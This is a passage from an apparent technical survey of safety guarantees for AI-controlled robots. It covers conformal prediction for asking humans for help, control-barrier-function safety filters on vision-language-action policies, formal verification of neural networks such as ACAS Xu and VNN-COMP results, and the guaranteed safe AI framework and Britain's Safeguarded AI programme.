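Asking for help nearly doubled the robot's success rate at sorting food, but it asked at least one question in 92 per cent of trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in ordinary use would probably ask less. The help rate matters as much as the success rate, because a robot that asked about everything would meet any guarantee of this kind but be useless.

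In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan often enough to meet the promised 85 per cent, but it completed only 76 per cent of its tasks because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of task success assumes that the robot can perform the chosen action, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the person answers faithfully. The first assumption is strong, because the policies tested in RoboChallenge would fail at most of their tasks even with perfect plans.

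In the kitchen test, KnowNo needed more help when it used a weaker model, GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. With this model, KnowNo still found the right plan 87 per cent of the time, but it needed help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67. This comparison did not use the physical robot.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to plan for a simulated robot that moves keys, balls and boxes around a grid. With a 95 per cent guarantee, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary training on correct plans reduced this to 12.7 per cent of steps, and adding a penalty for sets that contain other actions besides the right one reduced it to 9.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came from making the model better at the task.

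They also tried the same trained model with other promises, and the results show how expensive a strict one can be:

| Promised success | Correct plans, with help | Steps with a question | Missions planned without any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the promised success rate from 85 to 96 per cent increased the actual rate by only two points, because the robot was already doing much better than promised. But it also cut the share of missions the robot could plan on its own from 92 to 38 per cent.

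*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tested software agents that could ask for help while following written directions through scanned buildings. One navigation policy completed 71 per cent of its routes without help. It completed 77 per cent when it asked for help at 6 per cent of its decisions, 91 per cent when it asked at 32 per cent, and 99 per cent when it asked at 69 per cent. The helper was a simulator that always knew the right turn, and a tired or distracted person would do worse. The researchers also tried several levels of caution about when to ask on the test routes themselves, so these are not results for a setting chosen in advance.

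### What an average promise leaves out

A conformal guarantee holds only on average, so a robot can meet it and still always fail in one kind of situation. Suppose nine in ten of a robot's calibration examples show a tidy counter and the rest show a cluttered one. If the robot always keeps the right option on a tidy counter and always drops it on a cluttered one, it meets a 90 per cent guarantee but fails every time for someone with a cluttered kitchen.

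The guarantee also fails if the new situations differ from the calibration examples. Feliren and colleagues calibrated their method on whole routes, as KnowNo does with plans. When the test routes came from the same pool as the calibration routes, the share of routes with every correct turn in the set was within 0.2 percentage points of the guaranteed rate. When the test routes came from new buildings, only one of the six combinations of policy and dataset reached that rate. The average share of individual turns covered stayed above the target, but a robot can get lost if the set misses a single correct turn.

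A planner can still perform as promised after its environment shifts. Wang and colleagues moved theirs from keys and boxes to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and it still planned 98 per cent of 80 missions correctly with help. The theorem gave no reason to expect this result, and an engineer could have discovered it only by testing.

Conformal prediction is also easiest to use when the robot has a short list of options. In *CPNav* (2026), for example, a robot searches an unfamiliar building for an object, and a vision-language model scores each possible move. A vision-language-action model outputs continuous movements instead, so *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) generates several candidate movements and does not act if none looks safe enough. It reports that the policy's obvious internal signals of doubt do not work as scores when the candidates are small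 random variations of one another, because those signals measure the added variation rather than the policy's own uncertainty. The method has not yet been tested on real robots.

### A filter that slows the hand near a cup

A robot may choose the right bowl and still knock over a glass while reaching for it. To prevent this, engineers can put a filter between the policy and the motors. The filter checks each proposed movement and changes only the unsafe ones.

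Many such filters use a control barrier function h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative when unsafe. For an arm moving near a cup, h could be the distance between the gripper and the cup minus a margin of 2 centimetres. The safe set, h(x) ≥ 0, would then be every state in which the gripper is at least 2 centimetres from the cup.

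To keep the arm in the safe set, the filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The engineer chooses α, a positive number. With α = 10 per second, a gripper 10 centimetres outside the margin may approach at up to 100 centimetres a second. At 1 centimetre the limit is 10 centimetres a second, and at the margin the gripper must not move any closer. Under this rule h never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), so it can get close to zero but can't become negative.

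The filter then looks for the permitted movement u that is closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Suppose the gripper is 1 centimetre outside the margin, and the policy proposes to move at 30 centimetres a second towards the cup and 20 sideways. The filter cuts the approach speed to 10 centimetres a second. It keeps the sideways speed at 20 because sideways movement does not change the gap at that moment. If the policy had proposed an approach speed of 5 centimetres a second, the filter would have changed nothing.

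### Filters on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, to π0.5. The system has to construct h from camera images. A filter that treated every object as an obstacle would keep the gripper away from the thing it is supposed to pick up, so a vision-language model reads the instruction and names the object most likely to be in the way. Other software finds that object in the image, uses depth cameras to locate its surface, and fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h measures the separation between the two. Solving for the corrected movement takes about a third of a millisecond.

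The researchers tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 LIBERO tasks to which they had added obstacles. π0.5 avoided collisions in only 17 per cent of runs without the filter and in 69 per cent with it. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 58 to 68 per cent, probably because an arm that knocks things over often blocks its own way. On the long tasks, however, completion fell from 54 to 46 per cent.

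AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with moving obstacles in *Your Model Already Knows*. They gave a filter the obstacle's true starting position and never updated it. Averaged over four groups of tasks, collisions occurred in 71 per cent of runs with this filter and 76 per cent without one. Their system, KNOWS, tracks every object continuously. It uses the policy's internal activations to identify which object the arm is heading for and treats all the others as obstacles. KNOWS cut collisions to 27 per cent. When the obstacles stayed still, the filter given their true positions did somewhat better than KNOWS.

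Most of these filters guard only the gripper, but the forearm can also knock over a glass. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and follows the hazard by tracking points in the camera image. The table gives the main simulated results for all three filters, in per cent, all with π0.5 as the policy. The KNOWS figures are averages over its four groups of tasks.

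| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Tasks completed without filter | Tasks completed with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Still | 83 | 31 | 58 | 68 |
| KNOWS | Moving | 76 | 27 | 69 | 69 |
| Five ellipsoids | Still | 83 | 27 | 60 | 60 |
| Five ellipsoids | Mostly moving | 66 | 27 | 63 | 61 |

The filters greatly reduce collisions with little or no drop in completed tasks. Agarwal found a similar reduction on a physical SO-101 arm, which touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it. But every filter in the table still allowed a collision in more than a quarter of simulated runs, which seems hard to reconcile with a mathematical guarantee.

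### Why guaranteed filters still allow collisions

The theorem behind AEGIS assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle, located it accurately and enclosed all of it in the ellipsoid. But the software discards the outermost 20 per cent of the measured points to remove stray ones, which can also remove part of the object. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to such perception errors rather than to the control method, and partly to the unguarded forearm.

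Perception errors can weaken these safeguards. In Agarwal's tests with moving hazards, the tracked position was off by about 5 centimetres on average. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that learn from written rules what to avoid. They completed more tasks when given the obstacles' true positions than when working from images. With images, they still allowed many collisions on a grabbing task and a wiping task.

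Better perception would not be enough to prevent all collisions. In one of Agarwal's tests, the hazard moved 30 centimetres during the run. The unfiltered policy had collisions in 46 per cent of runs and the filtered one in 22 per cent. When the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator, the collision rate was still 18 per cent. This was partly because a run counted as a collision if the hazard moved by more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touched it. When only direct contact was counted, the average rate with this filter across all the tests was 13 per cent.

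The rest probably comes from assumptions about how the arm moves. The theory treats control as continuous, but the arm holds each command for a twentieth of a second. The filter also predicts the forearm's motion from the gripper's, but the simulated arm's joints do not always move as predicted. No ellipsoid covers the elbow or upper arm. When no movement satisfies all the constraints, Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original command, whereas KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Agarwal acknowledges all this and presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental finding rather than a guarantee.

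A filter can also keep the arm safe but prevent it from finishing its task. When Agarwal used a filter to protect all the arm's links from stationary obstacles, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 22 per cent. This is still an improvement, because most of those runs would otherwise have ended in collisions, but the task still isn't done. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains one cause. If an obstacle blocks the way, the safe movement closest to the policy's proposal may just hold the arm beside the obstacle at every step. The paper proposes keeping the safety constraint but favouring movements that lead around the obstacle.

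Another difficulty is that the policy learned from demonstrations in which no filter interfered. Hu and colleagues found that their filter caused a distribution shift by lifting the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes training on more varied demonstrations so that the policy can continue from wherever the filter leaves it.

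### Hazards that nobody has written down

Even with perfect cameras and motors, a filter enforces only the constraints it is given. AEGIS uses its vision-language model to identify only the most critical obstacle, so it doesn't protect a second glass on the other side of the plate. Park and colleagues treat everything except the target as an obstacle, which protects more objects, but only from collisions with the gripper.

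Many household dangers don't involve collisions, so a filter that only prevents collisions would let a robot tip a full mug over a laptop, leave a towel on a hot stove or put a metal bowl in the microwave. An engineer could write a constraint for each of these, for example by limiting the tilt of a full mug, but would have to think of it first and give the robot a way to tell that the mug is full.

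## Proving a system safe

The safeguards in the previous section operate without examining the inside of the model. In formal verification, software uses the network's parameters to try to prove that its output meets a requirement for every input in some range. This works well for small networks. An early success, in 2017, was with a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

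### Forty-five networks that advise aircraft

The system, ACAS Xu, originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the computers that regulators certify for aircraft. Its developers therefore replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to make a weak or strong turn left or right. The system then recommends the option with the lowest score.

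Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argue in *Reluplex* (2017) that such tests cannot rule out bad advice for inputs that fall between those tested. They instead wrote properties, each with a condition on the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when the other aircraft is directly ahead and the distance and speeds are within certain limits. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the condition but violates the requirement. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved.

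### Two neurons, four cases

The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs. One receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

We want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The "max" makes this awkward, but it disappears once we assume that each neuron is either on (it passes its total through) or off (it outputs zero). That gives four cases:

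| Neuron receiving x | Neuron receiving −x | Inputs for which this happens | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x |
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 |

In each case the output follows a simple linear formula, and its largest value is at most 1, so the property holds for every input. (Katz and colleagues use the same network as an example. They write that its output always equals its input, which is true only when x is not negative.)

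Every extra neuron doubles the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues also prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of explosive growth in the worst case.

In practice, a verifier can skip most of the cases by calculating bounds. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron in the example outputs at most 1, so y is at most 2. That would be enough to prove that y stays below 3. To prove that y never exceeds 1, the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. When x is positive, the second neuron outputs zero, so the bound falls to 1. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the bound is again 1. In a large network, fixing a few neurons tightens the bounds on many others. Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible, and Katz and colleagues found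 that after it had split on about 10 per cent of the neurons, the bounds often determined the rest.

These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With an aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| With a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
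| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With an aircraft close by and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| With a large difference in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large difference in height and "weak left" as the last advice, the network repeats it or says "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

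The proofs in the first row took just under eight hours in total, and those in the second took more than four and a half days. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real fault. The network's output differed from the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But the 35 failures in the third row were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers had not allowed for this when they wrote the property. A counterexample shows that a network does not meet a requirement, but a person still has to decide which of the two is wrong.

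### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines bounds with splitting, as in the two-neuron example, and does many of the calculations at once on a graphics processor. These are its results on five of the 24 sets of problems:

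| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Object recognition with a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

In the original work on ACAS Xu, checking some properties took days, and checks of others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

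The result for VGG16 is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because proofs about image classifiers usually cover only local robustness. This means that the network gives one particular picture the same label even after small changes to its pixels. Such a proof covers a huge number of slightly altered versions of that picture, but it does not cover other photographs.

Transformers are harder to verify because their internal calculations are more complicated than a ReLU, which is either on or off. The competition therefore uses tiny transformers with two or three layers. The changes to each pixel are also tiny, at 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this needs checking. The organisers of that set had removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so testing on it would rarely expose a mistaken claim of proof.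 ACT also gave ten wrong results on other sets.

The robot policies in earlier sections are far larger. OpenVLA-OFT has about 7.5 billion parameters, roughly 55 times as many as VGG16 and 100,000 times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems involving networks of up to 68 million parameters, partly because those networks have just five inputs. But a robot policy receives whole camera images as well as text.

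The range of inputs would also have to be much wider. In the competition's moving-camera problems, the camera shifts by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by as little as 0.00025 degrees. In the LIBERO-MOR tests, it shifted by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 15 degrees, which is thousands of times more. A proof for the competition's range would therefore be of little use if someone bumped the robot's camera. A proof about a single image would not be enough either, because a robot acts on hundreds of images in a row and each movement changes the next image.

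### Requirements that nobody can write in pixels

Even a much faster verifier would need a specification. Writing one is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, because "directly ahead" means that one of the five inputs, an angle, is close to zero. But nobody can write "do not damage the furniture" in this way for a robot that sees through a camera. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and there is no known formula for identifying the combinations that show a table leg in the arm's path. Engineers could train a second network to recognise table legs, but the specification would depend on that network, which might also be wrong.

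Local robustness is popular partly because nobody has to define what a picture shows. It requires only that the network give similar pictures the same label. However, if the original label is wrong, a proof of robustness just shows that the network makes the same mistake on similar pictures.

One set of competition problems uses a generative model. A network generates a picture of the view from a car, using one number for the distance to the vehicle in front and four for the surroundings. A second network uses the picture to estimate that distance. The verifier treats the two as a single network and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first. The requirement can then be stated in terms of distance rather than pixels, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never produces it.

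### A proof covers only its model

A proof about a network can also be correct and still leave out the cause of an accident. The ACAS Xu proofs cover the advice the networks give for a given set of five numbers, but not a sensor that gives the wrong distance or an aircraft that turns too slowly. They also do not show that following the advice prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues suggest studying that in future by combining their method with earlier work on safe flight paths.

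Some proofs include the machine's motion. In another set of 80 competition problems, the task is to show that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The two best tools solved all of them. In these problems, the drone is represented by a neural network trained to approximate equations for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The proofs would apply to a physical drone only if someone could also bound the error of that approximation and the effects of wind and worn motors.

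The verifier can also introduce errors. Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding do not guarantee a correct result. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one such result. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output its proofs so that separate software can check them.

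### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general framework for such proofs, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

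For a kitchen robot, the world model would describe how the arm, the cups and the people can move. The specification might say that the chance of breaking a cup in an hour must stay below one in 10,000. The verifier would then have to prove that the robot's policy meets this limit. This world model is a set of explicit assumptions that people can inspect, unlike the video generators that companies sell as world models.

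The proof can rely on a certificate instead of a long chain of logic. Certificates, whose use Ammann describes in *Safeguarded AI*, are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The energy formula for the robot joint in the first section is a simple example. For systems too complicated to analyse by hand, a neural network can learn a suitable formula and a verifier can check it. The network can be unreliable because the verifier rejects bad formulas.

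The framework separates the three difficulties. Better verifiers help with scale, but someone still has to write the specification and show that the world model is close enough to reality.

### Can anyone model the physical world?

The world model has drawn some of the strongest criticism. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal proofs need fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set. Even with complete rules, he argues, software could hardly obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed these limits, since engineers have known about them for decades.

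In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology. He says some proposals would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that researchers do not know what much of our RNA does.

How hard it is to prove a system safe depends on what the proof has to establish. To prove that no product of an AI system could ever harm a human body, we would need a model of the body that nobody has. It takes much less to prove that a wheeled robot stops before it hits a wall. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre a second, takes up to a tenth of a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels up to 0.1 metres before braking and 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres while braking, so it can stop within 35 centimetres. The engineer needs only a lower limit on how well the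 brakes work, not a full theory of friction.

But Dickson's objection still applies to that limit. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 60 centimetres to stop. The engineer can assume the worst floor and make the robot stop earlier, but a robot that allows for every possible error may be too cautious to be useful. For example, if an arm must stay 5 centimetres away from a cup because its camera might be wrong by that much, it can't pick the cup up.

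### Proving something simpler than the network

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepts that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of big challenges. But he expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, so past experience may be a poor guide to both the need for proofs and how hard they are to produce. He wants makers of self-driving vehicles to provide machine-checkable certificates based on models of every level of the system. He says effective techniques already exist for chips, operating systems and other software.

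A better answer to the objection that the physical rules are incomplete is to prove less. Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a monitor that runs alongside it and a backup controller, with a proof that covers how they behave together. For the wheeled robot, the main controller could be a network with billions of parameters. The monitor would compare the distance to the wall with the 35 centimetres needed to stop, and the backup would apply the brakes. The proof needs no facts about the network, because the backup takes over regardless of what the network proposes. It does assume that the distance sensor is accurate, and this kind of assumption failed in many tests of run-time filters.

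A different approach is to replace the network with an ordinary program that can be proved correct. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a network that learned to add numbers. His team's software analyzed the network and produced Python code that does the same job. The team then used Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

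Tegmark called this a toy example, though he said his team would soon publish tests on a wider range of tasks. Addition has a short, exact method for software to find, but it is much less clear that a short program exists for recognising a crumpled towel.

### AI that writes the proofs

Proofs have traditionally taken experts a long time, but AI is beginning to change this. A team built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, scored 2,344. This shows that AI can help produce a good verifier, but it does not make networks the size of a robot policy any easier to verify.

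Proofs that AI writes about software have much the same limitation, because a checker can reject a wrong proof but can't check whether the specification matches what people wanted. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must understand and audit them.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to build verified software but says that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. A chatbot running on fully verified servers could still give dangerous advice. He also argues that developers who built only verified software, instead of generally capable AI, would be unable to compete.

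### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that let an AI act only after checking a proof that the action is safe.

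ARIA has since changed course twice. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders had come to expect ordinary progress in AI to soon supply many of the capabilities they had meant to fund. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for that phase went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann then became the programme's director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announced a shift towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In her plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

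Its newest projects mostly concern computers rather than robots. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight of them to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use are correct, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. This is a sensible place to start, because a requirement such as "this program never reads another program's memory" is about things inside the computer, so engineers can state it exactly without modelling friction or human behaviour. But success there would leave the hardest parts of the kitchen robot's guarantee unsolved. Ammann lists robots in human environments among the possible applications but reports no results for them.

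The most striking physical test she cites comes from HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. Its engineers put formally verified software on real machines, including a manned helicopter, and teams of friendly hackers then attacked them. The verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood the attacks. This is strong evidence that proofs about software can still hold when it runs on a physical machine. However, the engineers had proved that the software did what its specification required, which is a much narrower claim than that the helicopter would fly safely.
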